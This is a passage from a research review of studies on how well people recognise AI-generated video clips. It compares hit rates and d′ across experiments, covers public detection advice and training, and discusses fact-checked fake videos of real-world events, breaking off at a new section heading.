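Results for individual generators in DF26 vary widely around the average. In this table, each generator's d′ is calculated from its own hit rate and the same false-alarm rate of 24.0%.

| Generator | Made from | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% | 1.43 |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% | 1.39 |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% | 0.92 |
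| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% | 0.76 |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Picture | 46.0% | 0.61 |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% | 0.59 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% | 0.52 |
| Wan 2.2 | Picture | 33.6% | 0.28 |
| LTX 2.3 | Picture | 25.2% | 0.04 |

Each row is based on 96 to 132 answers, so chance could shift a hit rate by seven to ten percentage points either way. The differences among the five generator settings with hit rates between 42.7% and 52.1% may therefore be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the four commercial generators (Grok, Wan 2.6, Kling and Veo) made no clips of official statements.

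Viewers did worst on LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips. They called 25.2% of them fake, almost the same as the 24.0% for real clips. This result would be expected if the clips contained no visible evidence that they were generated, although some detection software did find traces in them. With 107 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 33%, so viewers may have noticed a little.

A high rank in an arena, where votes reflect taste, did not make a generator's clips harder to recognise as AI. Of the seven generators, Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest Elo score for text-to-video in August 2026 (1,221), and viewers recognised its clips most often. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest score (1,016), and viewers recognised fewer than half of its clips.

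Compression may have helped the open generators. Their clips averaged 0.7 to 1.2 megabits per second, compared with 3.3 for the real clips and 2.6 to 4.9 for those from commercial generators. In *Impact of Encoding on Perceived Quality and Authenticity of GenAI Videos*, Prenzel, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues compressed 150 generated clips and 50 real ones to five levels of quality. At lower bitrates, people were less likely to accept real clips as authentic but more likely to accept generated clips of medium quality, perhaps because compression hid some of their artefacts. Social media platforms also compress video, so the same could happen there.

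However, compression cannot explain the whole pattern. Wan 2.2's clips had an average bitrate of about 0.7 whether they were generated from text or from a picture, but viewers spotted 52.1% of the text-based clips and 33.6% of the picture-based ones.

Clips from open generators were harder to spot than clips from commercial ones in one study and easier in another. In DF26, viewers caught about 41% of clips from open generators and 65% from commercial ones. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), viewers caught 68.6% from open generators and 52.9% from commercial ones.

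### Runway's test

Runway, which sells video generators, tested its own model, Gen-4.5, on many more people. *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, reports on 1,043 participants who each watched ten real clips and ten generated ones. The real clips came from a stock footage library, and Gen-4.5 generated its clips from their first frames. All clips lasted five seconds, and people could watch each one for up to ten seconds.

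The company generated each clip once, with default settings, and did not replace failures, so these were not hand-picked examples.

Participants were right 57.1% of the time (56.1% on generated clips and 58.0% on real ones), which gives a d′ of 0.36, about half the DF26 figure. Guessing would almost never produce this accuracy over more than 20,000 answers, so people did notice something. The similar rates for real and generated clips show only that participants did not favour either answer, since even an excellent judge could have similar rates. Runway instead takes them as a sign that viewers had no systematic way of spotting fakes.

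The company put more weight on the finding that only 99 people, or 9.5%, got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. Someone guessing would score that high about 2% of the time. The company concluded that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" its clips from real video.

A 20-clip test is too short to reliably identify people who can spot generated clips. With a pass mark of 15, someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run would fail 58% of such tests.

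The 9.5% doesn't show that there is a small group of expert spotters either. If everyone had exactly the same skill and was right 57.1% of the time, the share scoring 15 or more would be

Σ C(20, k) · 0.571ᵏ · 0.429²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 8.0%, for k from 15 to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to get k clips right out of 20. If everyone were equally skilled, we would expect about 83 high scorers, compared with about 22 if everyone were guessing. Runway found 99. An equally skilled group would produce that many about 4% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that people differed in ability. The calculation treats all clips as equally hard. If everyone saw the same mix of easy and hard clips, we would expect slightly fewer than 83 high scorers from an equally skilled group.

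Runway benefits from a result like this. It had released Gen-4.5's image-to-video function that same week, and it described the output of leading generators as "virtually indistinguishable from real video". The published numbers support the weaker claim that most people recognised the clips only slightly more often than chance.

Runway's results also varied by subject. Accuracy was 58% to 65% for clips of faces, hands and actions, but 45% to 47% for animals and architecture. The company does not say whether these percentages include the real clips. If they do, viewers labeled real clips of animals and buildings as generated more often than they labeled the generated clips that way.

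Faces were hard to judge in *Seeing is no longer Believing*, a small student survey at Maastricht University by Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues. Participants watched 20 silent clips, some real and some made with 2025 versions of Veo and Sora. Accuracy was 48.2% for human faces, 51.6% for product advertisements, 56.5% for nature and 61.9% for crowds. The crowd result fits the expectation that generators struggle with many small figures, but the survey used a convenience sample and included only 109 of its 175 participants.

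Overall accuracy in the Maastricht survey was 52.4%. This figure covers real and generated clips together, so 50% is chance. The comparable figure for DF26 is 64.3%; its 52.6% figure measures something different. Sprenger and colleagues do not give separate results for real and generated clips, so readers cannot calculate d′ from their poster.

### Are clips made from a picture harder to spot?

A generated clip should be harder to spot when its first frame is a real photograph, and the DF26 results partly support this. When clips started from a photograph, the share that viewers caught was 20 percentage points lower for LTX 2.3 and 18 points lower for Wan 2.2. For HunyuanVideo 1.5 it was three points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

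Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found the reverse. They showed 18 real and 18 generated clips of films, historical scenes and natural environments to 87 people with no professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video production. The clips had no sound and lasted roughly 8 to 12 seconds, and participants could replay them as often as they liked. Participants were right 60% of the time overall.

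| Type of clip | Generator | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | LTX Video | 79% | 1.16 |
| Outpainting | Wan VACE | 49% | 0.33 |
| Text-to-video | Veo 3 | 43% | 0.18 |

In outpainting, the generator extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame, so part of the picture is real. The d′ values are based on the study's false-alarm rate of 36%.

The study cannot show that image-to-video is easier to recognise, because it used a different generator for each method. LTX Video is an early model from the family that includes LTX 2.3, whereas Veo 3 was one of the leading commercial generators of 2025. The 79% may simply reflect worse clips from LTX Video. Shykula and colleagues made a better comparison by changing only the method and keeping the same generator.

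Differences between the scenes may also explain part of the conflict. In a five-second clip of someone talking in a chair, most of the real first frame can stay unchanged. The generator has to create much more new imagery for a film scene or a landscape seen from a moving camera, and a 12-second clip has more time to drift from its first frame.

Each method also had only six clips, two for each theme, so a single bad clip could change a result considerably. Five designers made several candidates for each condition and chose the best, so the hit rates reflect carefully selected clips more than typical output. The paper appeared at a conference in December 2025 and again online in November 2026, but its results apply to the generators of 2025.

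Viewers called 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated, which is less than half the time overall. Sarfraz and colleagues also write that viewers tended to assume clips were AI-generated, but these figures, which are their own, don't show that. Landscapes were an exception, since viewers called about 52% of the real ones generated. They called 61% of the outpainted landscapes generated, which is only slightly more, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.2).

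### Everyday scenes and physics experiments

The largest independent study of ordinary scenes in this group, *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), tested 973 US adults in November 2025. Each person watched nine generated and nine real clips, silent and looping, on different topics such as cats playing, glaciers melting and people cooking. The generated clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The researchers had screened them for realism and tested candidates on 100 other people, so these too were better than average output.

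Participants correctly identified 61.5% of generated clips and 63.5% of real ones, or 62.5% overall. Their average d′ was 0.66, and on average they didn't favour either answer.

The lowest-scoring quarter of participants averaged 45%, worse than guessing, and the highest-scoring quarter averaged 82%. Much of this spread is due to luck. If everyone had a 62.5% chance of judging each clip correctly, luck alone would produce averages of roughly 48% and 77% for the bottom and top quarters in a test with 18 clips. The actual spread was slightly wider, which suggests that people differ in skill, but by much less than their scores differ. With new clips, the top quarter would probably average around 68%.

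People were poor at predicting their own scores. Before the test, the lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right, and the highest-scoring quarter expected 64%. The average prediction was almost exactly correct, but only because the lowest scorers overestimated themselves and the highest scorers underestimated themselves. When asked to rank themselves among 100 American adults, participants also placed themselves about 13 points too high.

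*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest accuracy, from a much smaller experiment. In a laboratory, 40 people watched each of 20 five-second clips twice. Half the clips were real recordings of simple physical events, and half were versions that Veo 3.1 generated from the same first frames. None showed people. Participants judged 78.4% of the clips correctly. If they mistook real clips for generated ones as often as the reverse, their d′ was about 1.6, twice the figure for DF26.

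These scenes show what is hard to generate. In one clip, a dispenser pours grapefruit juice into a glass, but the level in the glass does not change. Students in the DF26 study caught only 47.5% of Veo 3.1's clips of people talking, where there is no liquid to watch. The two studies also differed in their starting pictures and viewers, among other things, but the subject of a clip probably matters a great deal.

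Watching twice may have helped too. In an earlier study, *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, another 40 people were 70.8% accurate on physics clips and 62.0% accurate on professional footage. The physics result is the fairer comparison with 78.4%, but differences between the clips could also explain the gap.

Shi and colleagues then showed 50 more people clips from Sora 2, Kling 3.0, Runway Gen-4.5, Pika 2.2 and Adobe Firefly. They report realism scores from 1 to 5, with a 5 recorded whenever a viewer took a clip for real. Of the 300 generated clips, 165 averaged more than 3. They do not report how many of the clips people recognised as generated.

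### Are people getting worse at it?

Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers on deepfakes, cited by Shykula and colleagues, found that people detected them with accuracy close to chance. Most of the fakes in those papers came from older methods, so the finding is weak evidence of how well people can spot clips from today's generators.

*As Good as a Coin Toss*, published in 2025, tested 1,276 people in an online survey designed to resemble a social media feed. Participants correctly identified 50.7% of the silent videos as real or synthetic. Across all images, sound recordings and videos, they recognised 38.8% of the synthetic items and 64.6% of the authentic ones. These rates give a d′ of 0.09, the lowest of any study here.

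| Study | Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | People talking, seven generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Films, history and nature, three generators | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Runway | Stock footage, Gen-4.5 | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
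| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | Images, sound and video from older tools | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.09 |

Most of these values come from pooled answers. Xue and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and averaged the results, but pooling the participants' answers gives nearly the same value, 0.64.

The study with the oldest material has the lowest sensitivity, so the table does not show a steady decline as generators improved. It also does not show that people have become better at spotting AI, because the studies used different kinds of media and different viewers, and some let participants replay a clip many times. DF26 has the highest d′ but the second-lowest hit rate, because its viewers rarely judged real clips to be AI-generated.

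The false-alarm rates differ partly because the real footage differs. Runway's stock clips, for instance, may have looked polished enough to arouse suspicion. Mixing real and AI clips in one test may also raise the false-alarm rate. In an experiment with 100 people, *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) found that those who first saw AI videos had less confidence in the authentic videos that followed.

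To measure change over time, researchers would have to show clips from older and newer generators to the same people under the same conditions. Das reports such a comparison for still images in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Detection rates for video may have fallen similarly, but none of these video studies measured the change.

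There also appears to be no published viewer study of the generators released since the end of July 2026, including Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. The newest generator in DF26, LTX 2.3, came out in March. Besides differing in picture quality, the latest generators make clips of 15 to 30 seconds with sound, while most of the tests used silent clips of about five seconds. A longer clip gives viewers more chances to notice an error. Sound may also help them. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, accuracy on the same 30 videos rose from 50.7% without sound to 55.9% with it. But those soundtracks came from older tools, and a better synthetic voice could just as easily make a clip more convincing.

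## What do viewers look for, and does looking harder help?

Most people who suspect a clip is AI-generated look for visible errors, such as a warped object or an odd movement. There is little evidence that looking harder makes them much more accurate. Looking harder can also make them suspicious of real footage, as has happened in an online community that judges both pictures and videos.

### Where people look

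Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary viewing with a deliberate search for AI, using an eye tracker to record where people's gaze rested and when it jumped to another point. They released the study in February as *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, and a journal published it in June as *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*.

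Forty people each watched 40 five-second clips, half of them real and half generated by Veo 3.1. None of the clips showed an identifiable person. People watched the first 20 clips normally and described each one in a sentence, then said whether each of the other 20 was AI-generated.

The 40 viewers were right 66.4% of the time on average, and 36 of them did better than 50%. They mistook generated clips for real ones in 18.1% of all judgments, and real clips for generated ones in 15.5%. Because half the clips were real, these figures give a hit rate of about 64%, a false-alarm rate of 31% and a d′ of 0.85. The students in DF26, who judged clips of people talking, had a d′ of 0.77.

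When people searched for signs of AI in the generated clips, their eyes made longer jumps and rested for less time at each point. In one clip, a balloon bursts while a stick on a rotating stand turns into two. People watching normally looked mainly at the balloon and then at its remains, but when searching for AI they spread their gaze more widely and looked more at the stand. An eye-catching event can therefore draw attention away from an error elsewhere in the picture. Everyone did the search second, though, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the change.

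People's gaze hardly differed between real and generated clips. The only clear difference during the search was larger pupils for generated clips, but the researchers had not matched the clips for brightness, which also affects pupil size.

Viewers' beliefs about a clip made more difference. Those who mistook a generated clip for a real one looked at more points than those who recognised it as generated. The researchers conclude that a viewer's belief drives their gaze, but what viewers find as they look could also shape their belief. Someone who spots an error may keep looking at it, while someone who finds nothing goes on searching.

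Another of their examples fits this explanation. An orange ball rolls quickly across the picture while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who took the clip for real had searched widely, but they had looked more at other parts of the picture.

Afterwards, 25 people described a logical strategy, such as looking for violations of physics, and 15 described an intuitive one, such as noticing that everything looked too perfect. The logical group looked at more points, and their eyes made shorter jumps between them. The researchers compared the two groups' eye movements but not their accuracy, so the results don't show which strategy works better.

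Gaze is also hard to interpret by itself, because a long look can mean confusion as well as interest. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of gaze studies, describes an experiment in which viewers looked longer at AI-written subtitles than at professional ones but understood less.

Extra viewing time does not guarantee accurate judgments either. Xue and colleagues played each clip on a continuous loop, and people still misjudged more than a third of the clips. They might have done worse with a single viewing, but the study did not test this.

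### What an online community looks for

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post pictures and videos and discuss whether they are real. Elmas (2026) analysed the forum's activity from May 2025 to April 2026 in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*. Some members test the others by posting items whose origin they already know, and a bot privately asks these posters for the answer. Twelve hours after the post appears, the bot publishes the answer and a score for how strongly the comments lean towards AI.

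Elmas had a confirmed answer and a score for 285 of these test posts. The community was right about 72.3% of them, while always answering "real" would have been right for about 58%. The community missed 24 of the 119 generated items and mistook 55 of the 166 real ones for generated. This gives a d′ of 1.27, well above the 0.77 in DF26.

The comparison is rough because most of the posts were still pictures and members could read each other's arguments. Only 37% of test posts had a confirmed answer, and people may have been more eager to confirm some answers than others.

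Of the 285 posts, 44 were videos. The community missed 3 of the 21 generated clips and mistook 8 of the 23 real ones for generated, so it was right 75% of the time. With so few videos, its true accuracy could be from about 61% to 85%. Elmas ranks video as the easiest type of media, but the community was right about 72% of photographs, so the difference may be due to chance. The study does not identify the generators, and it ended before the release of Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0.

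To find out what members look for, Elmas used AI models to sort 10,745 comments by the reason or reasons each gave.

| Reason | Share of comments | Of these, share that concluded "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A visible or audible feature | 70.5% | 58.5% |
| Whether the scene is plausible | 20.7% | 57.2% |
| Consistency between frames or pictures | 10.4% | 48.3% |
| Knowledge of AI | 8.1% | 37.8% |
| Expert knowledge of the subject | 4.4% | 34.9% |
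| Provenance, such as a reverse image search | 3.9% | 31.7% |

In 53.1% of all comments, members concluded that the item was AI-generated. Those who cited their knowledge of AI were less likely than average to reach that conclusion, perhaps because they could explain why an odd detail was not a sign of AI.

Among comments about visible or audible features, 25.6% mentioned general artefacts such as blurring or warping, 22.0% the scene or background, and 19.1% physics or motion. Only 12.8% mentioned anatomy, which includes hands, faces and limbs. Members took garbled text as a sign of AI and legible text as a sign of a real picture. Sound came up in only 4.2% of these comments, but 74.3% of the members who mentioned it concluded that the item was AI.

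These percentages show what members concluded, not how often they were right. Elmas calls provenance one of the most reliable cues. This is plausible because finding the original upload can settle the question, but the study does not report accuracy for each cue.

### One person can find the source for everyone

In February 2026 the bot began publishing short summaries of the discussions. Provenance appeared in 20.6% of 821 summaries, about 5.3 times the 3.9% rate in individual comments. Elmas calls this a 4.3-fold amplification, but that figure counts only the increase.

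Elmas argues that group discussion works as a filter, because one member who finds the source can persuade everyone else. Part of the increase may be simple arithmetic. If six people comment and each has a 3.9% chance of mentioning provenance, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.039)⁶ ≈ 21%

We can infer little from the 3.9% about how often people check sources elsewhere, partly because of the forum's rules. Members may not give away the answer to a test post, which discourages them from linking to the original. However, most of the summaries covered posts from people who wanted to know the answer themselves, where this rule did not apply.

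A small group can still reach the wrong verdict. For each test post, Elmas took a majority vote among the members who explained their verdicts. The majority was right on 85% of 27 posts with at least four such comments, but on only 45% of 20 posts with three. In nine of the eleven errors on those 20 posts, the majority had called a real item AI.

### What suspicion costs

The community became more suspicious during the year. Elmas estimates that the odds of it misjudging a real post rose by about 16% a month. At that rate, a 20% chance of a false accusation would grow to about 53% in ten months.

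Its accuracy on generated posts rose at a similar rate, although the trend was slightly less certain (p = 0.056). The two changes roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not fall significantly, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that it did. Members seem to have lowered their threshold for saying "AI" without getting better at telling real and generated posts apart. The cause is unclear because both the generators and the mix of posts were changing.

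Seeing generated videos can also make people suspicious of real ones. For *Seeing Is Not Believing*, researchers at the MIT Media Lab divided 100 people into two groups. One group first watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, and the other watched videos made by humans. Both groups then watched human-made videos.

The researchers measured doubts about whether the later videos were authentic, confidence in judging them, disruption of people's sense of what was real, and feelings of social connection. The group that had seen AI videos reported more doubt and disruption, less confidence and weaker social connection. These people felt differently about real videos, but they did not necessarily misjudge more of them. That group also switched from AI videos to real ones, while the other group did not switch, so the contrast may have caused some of the doubt.

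### Overconfidence and sharing

Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* reports that 71% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in November 2025 said they were at least somewhat confident they could recognise AI video, including 11% who were completely confident.

That same month, Xue and colleagues used their test of 973 people to study how such confidence relates to sharing. After judging each of the 18 clips, people rated how certain they were, from 0% to 100%, and how likely they would be to share the clip in a chat with family or friends, from 1 to 7.

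People's average certainty (63.7%) was close to their average accuracy (62.5%), but those who scored higher were barely more certain than those who scored lower. The lowest-scoring quarter were 62% certain and 45% accurate, while the highest-scoring quarter were 67% certain and 82% accurate. Luck explains much of the difference in scores, but these results still suggest that certainty is a poor guide to accuracy.

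The researchers distinguished three forms of overconfidence. The table shows how many points willingness to share changed on the seven-point scale when each form increased by one standard deviation (a typical difference between people). The figures take account of characteristics such as age, education and use of AI tools.

| Form | Calculation | Change, considered alone | Change, with the other two forms held constant |
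|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Predicted score minus actual score | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Overplacement | Predicted rank minus actual rank | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| Overprecision | Certainty minus accuracy | +0.27 | +0.33 |

When the researchers considered all three together, only overprecision had a clear link with willingness to share. Willingness was about a third of a point higher for each standard deviation of overprecision, which is a large difference of about 21 percentage points. Average willingness was low, at 2.44. Frequent use of AI tools had a stronger link, at 0.59 points per standard deviation.

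People were about half a point less willing to share a clip if they thought it was generated. Whether the clip really was generated made a difference of only 0.04 points once the researchers accounted for that belief.

Excess certainty seemed to strengthen the effect of people's beliefs on their willingness to share a clip. People with more of it were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were generated.

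The study does not show that overconfidence causes sharing. People judged each clip just before saying whether they would share it, which may have made its origin seem more important than it would in a normal feed. Overprecision is certainty minus accuracy, so either high certainty or low accuracy can raise it. Someone may also knowingly share a generated clip because it is funny, without meaning to deceive anyone.

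People who rated their AI literacy highly did better on the test but were also more overconfident. Part of this link may arise because the literacy questions covered whether people could tell when they were dealing with AI.

### Does public advice still start with hands?

FOX Chicago's early 2026 guide, *Yes, I'm real*, calls hands "your first clue". It then recommends checking eyes, mouths and backgrounds, and trusting a feeling that something looks too polished. AI video can still get hands wrong, but normal-looking hands are weak evidence that a clip is real.

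The advice to trust your instincts could also lead viewers to mistake a real person for an AI-generated one. The station wrote the guide after viewers questioned whether a real speaker in one of its own TikTok videos was AI-generated.

*5 simple ways to spot a fake AI video* (Ngo, 2026) instead starts with watermarks, then covers distorted text, questionable sources and instinct.

AI Forensics' *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery*, which the European non-profit updated in March 2026, is more detailed. It suggests this order:

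1. Look for labels, hashtags and watermarks, and check the account's history.
2. Examine the picture for artefacts.
3. Watch the movement slowly or frame by frame.
4. Trace where the clip came from, for instance with a reverse image search of one frame or a search for news reports of the event.

The first step can work even when the clip has no visible errors. An account that posts convincing AI videos today may still have much cruder ones from a year ago on its profile. A missing label is little evidence that a video is real, since AI Forensics found that at least half of the AI content on platforms such as TikTok had none.

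The guide still includes hands, but only as one sign among many, and it warns that parts of its advice will soon be out of date. It asks for more than one sign before concluding that something is probably AI. This is more cautious than relying on a single odd detail, but a long list also gives people more chances to find something odd in a real clip, especially if compression has blurred it.

Some of the guide's rules are also too simple. It says that under a single light such as the sun, all shadows must face the same direction. Shadows of upright objects on level ground do, but perspective can make them point in different directions in the picture. A viewer who applied the rule literally could reject a real photograph as fake.

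The guide puts provenance last because it orders the steps partly by difficulty. For a clip presented as footage of a newsworthy event, it may make sense to search for the source earlier. If a reliable outlet has already published the original footage, there is no need to check the clip for visual errors such as extra fingers.

### Can people learn to do better?

There appears to be no published controlled test of whether training helps people recognise clips from recent video generators. The closest evidence comes from still images.

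In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute training session. Their randomised experiment compared each analyst's performance with and without the training, across 2,544 judgments. Training raised overall accuracy by 9 percentage points and accuracy on real images by 14.2 points. If half the images were real, accuracy on generated ones rose by about 4 points. The training therefore mainly reduced how often analysts mistook real images for generated ones.

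In earlier studies described by Kamali and colleagues, training often made people better at recognising generated images but more sceptical of real ones. A test of training should therefore report results for real and generated items separately, because a higher detection rate for generated items may only mean that people have become more suspicious. Kamali and colleagues also cite a comparison of five short lessons, the most effective of which pointed out typical artefacts.

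The analysts' improvement may not carry over to ordinary viewers or to video. Analysts judge evidence for a living, and people cannot learn from still images to notice a leg that changes sides or a ball that falls too slowly. Training based on one generator's artefacts may also become less useful when the next version appears. A good test would use new clips from generators that the training had not covered, and would be repeated some weeks later.

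The study *Is this real?* found that people with stronger analytical thinking and better internet skills were better at telling deepfake videos from real ones. This is a correlation, so it does not show that teaching these skills would improve detection.

Telling people how they scored may not be enough to improve their accuracy. Xue and colleagues cite earlier research on news judgments in which such feedback made people less confident but no more accurate. Lower confidence might still make people hesitate before sharing a video, but nobody seems to have tested this.

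## Why do ordinary, believable scenes deceive?

Ordinary scenes deceive because viewers judge the event as well as the picture. If the event seems likely, they need little visual evidence to accept the clip as real, and clips from good generators give them little reason to doubt it. This explanation is based mostly on arithmetic and confirmed fakes, because researchers have barely tested how the likelihood of an event affects viewers' judgments.

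### How the premise and the picture combine

Bayes' rule describes how far new evidence should change a belief. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1. For a clip that looks real, the rule is

odds after viewing = odds before viewing × (share of real clips that look real / share of generated clips that look real)

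The students in DF26 judged 76% of real clips and 47.4% of generated ones to be real. When a viewer like them thinks a clip is real, the odds that it is real should rise by a factor of about 1.6 (0.76/0.474). When the viewer thinks it is fake, those odds should fall to about 46% of what they were (0.240/0.526).

| Chance that the clip is real, before viewing | After viewing, if it looks real | After viewing, if it looks fake |
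|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 62% | 31% |
| 20% | 29% | 10% |

What a viewer already believes about whether a clip is real matters far more here than how it looks. A viewer who thinks a clip is 95% likely to be real should still think it 90% likely after deciding that it looks fake, while one who starts at 20% should stay doubtful even if the clip looks perfect.

These figures are illustrations. DF26 tested clips of people talking, with no story attached, and Bayes' rule describes how people should reason, which may differ from how they actually reason.

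How often accusations of fakery are right also depends on how common fakes are. If one clip in ten is generated, viewers like these are right only about one time in five when they call a clip fake. If half of all clips were generated, they would be right about 69% of the time. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports an estimate by the forensics researcher Hany Farid that half of widely viewed online content is fake. His estimate covers fake content in general, so the share of video that is generated could be quite different.

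An event can also be real when the clip is not. The chance that a clip is genuine footage of an event is

chance that the event happened × chance that the clip is genuine, if the event happened

Suppose everyone knows that an attack took place, but half the clips said to show it are generated. Before examining a clip, a viewer should put the chance that it is real at 50%, then raise that to 62% if it looks real. A viewer who assumes the clip is real because the attack was real starts at 100%, and no visual error can lower that.

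### Real events, invented footage

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al-Udeid in Qatar, the largest US military base in the Middle East. A video of explosions then circulated as footage of the attack. Full Fact's *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase* identified a watermark from OpenAI's Sora, then still in its first version. James O'Brien, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that the smoke was too clearly outlined and too well lit, and that the explosions produced no shockwave.

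Genuine videos of the attack showed bright flashes in the sky as air defences intercepted most of the missiles, so the real event looked less spectacular than the fake. EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, reported that a viral video about the attack was reshared thousands of times on X.

A clip from November 2026 with an equally believable premise appeared to show a woman stumbling on a treadmill and falling out of a gym window. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* of 19 November 2026 traced the idea to a fatal accident in Indonesia in 2024. Anyone who searched for the story would have found a real death that matched the video, which could easily have made the fake more convincing.

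On 30 August 2026 President Trump posted two videos of explosions at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, with the words "Kharg island being blown to smithereens!!!" The attack they showed never happened, but many people had reason to expect one. The Reuters reporters Stewart and Lawder noted that the United States and Iran had exchanged attacks only hours earlier, for the first time since July. People had also publicly discussed an attack on Kharg for months. In March, according to Kurdistan24's *Trump Accuses Iran of Using AI to Spread False War Footage*, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy warned of the consequences for world energy prices.

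The videos appeared on the president's official account (Lead Stories, *Fact Check*, 31 August 2026), so checking the source would have made them more believable. At first it was unclear whether the post was a threat or a report of an attack in progress. *Trump says Iran's Kharg is being 'blown to smithereens'* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Reuters ran detection software and judged the footage most likely synthetic. Several hours later there was still no evidence of an attack. Al-Monitor (2026) then reported that none had taken place and that Iran called the post "laughable". These reports show that the videos were false, but not how many people believed them.

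Small, pleasant scenes can also fool people who work in the media. On the same day, an editor at Townhall Media, a conservative US publisher, posted a clip of a baby kissing a street performer posing as a statue. Novak (2026), in *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See*, writes that the editor shared it in earnest. The clip was spreading well on X until other users added a correction, called a Community Note, saying that it was AI-generated. Its traffic then collapsed. This was one editor's post, not a news report, but it shows that even a professional may not think to check an ordinary scene.

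### Old fakes and old footage

A fake can still fool people after it has been exposed. In October 2026 a video of a large ship disappearing under a wave spread as real footage. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* of 8 October 2026, copies labelled as AI-generated had been online since at least March. Two detection tools, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, classified the video as likely AI-generated, and the probable generator was Seedance 2, according to Hive. Nobody has identified the original creator.

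A clip of US soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway circulated for even longer. Lead Stories identified it as AI-generated in April 2026, but President Trump posted it seven months later, on 15 November, as Willis (2026) reported in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*.

A believable premise can deceive people without any AI. On 19 April 2026 a US destroyer fired on the Iranian cargo ship Touska, and within hours people were sharing a video of a burning vessel as the aftermath. *This video shows a 2025 oil tankers collision* (Tuquero, 2026) identified the footage as two tankers that had collided near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025. PolitiFact, which published the check, reports that people had already misrepresented the video twice, in March as a US tanker hit by Iran and a few weeks later as a Liberian-flagged ship under Iranian attack.

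Every frame of that video was camera footage and only the caption was false, so looking for bad hands, wrong shadows or impossible physics would have revealed nothing. Checks for artefacts can show that a clip is generated, but not that it depicts the event in its caption.

### What a short, rough clip hides

A short clip can end before an error appears. In September 2026 a video appeared to show an airliner spinning across a runway and hitting vehicles. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* of 29 September 2026 reported that the plane seemed to run over several workers, who emerged unharmed moments later. If the maker had cut the clip just before they reappeared, viewers would not have seen that error. Other evidence would have remained, since the video had carried an AI label on TikTok and Hive rated it 73.1% likely to be AI.

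Short clips also leave out what happened before and after the main event, and they give viewers less time to notice a street sign, a landmark or a bystander's reaction that contradicts the caption. Real phone videos often start late and stop early, so a missing beginning does not look suspicious.

Low resolution hides small errors. Halving the width and height of a 720p video leaves fingers only three or four pixels wide, even on a person who fills the frame, and a fused pair may look like ordinary blur. A lower frame rate can hide brief errors. A hand that passes through a cup for four frames at 24 frames a second does so for only one or two at 8 frames a second.

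Viewers can mistake the remaining errors for normal effects of a familiar camera style. They expect a home security camera to produce grainy pictures and a phone to shake during an explosion. By Bayes' rule, an oddity is evidence that a clip is generated only if it is rarer in real clips than in generated ones. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

| | Generated clips with smeared faces | Real clips with smeared faces | Effect of a smear on the odds that a clip is generated |
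|---|---|---|---|
| Studio interview | 30% | 1% | 30 times higher |
| Security camera at night | 60% | 40% | 1.5 times higher |

In this example, smears are twice as common in generated security-camera clips as in generated studio clips. But a smear in a security-camera clip is much weaker evidence that the clip is generated, because real security footage often has smears too.

A fixed camera also makes the generator's work easier, because the walls, doorstep and parked car can stay the same throughout.

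Viewers may also have nothing to compare a scene with. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a wave of viral AI videos in which enormous whales surface beside boats. Most people have never seen this happen, so they may not know how fast a whale rises or how much water it displaces. But they know that whales sometimes come near boats, which makes the premise believable.

### How well do people judge crisis footage?

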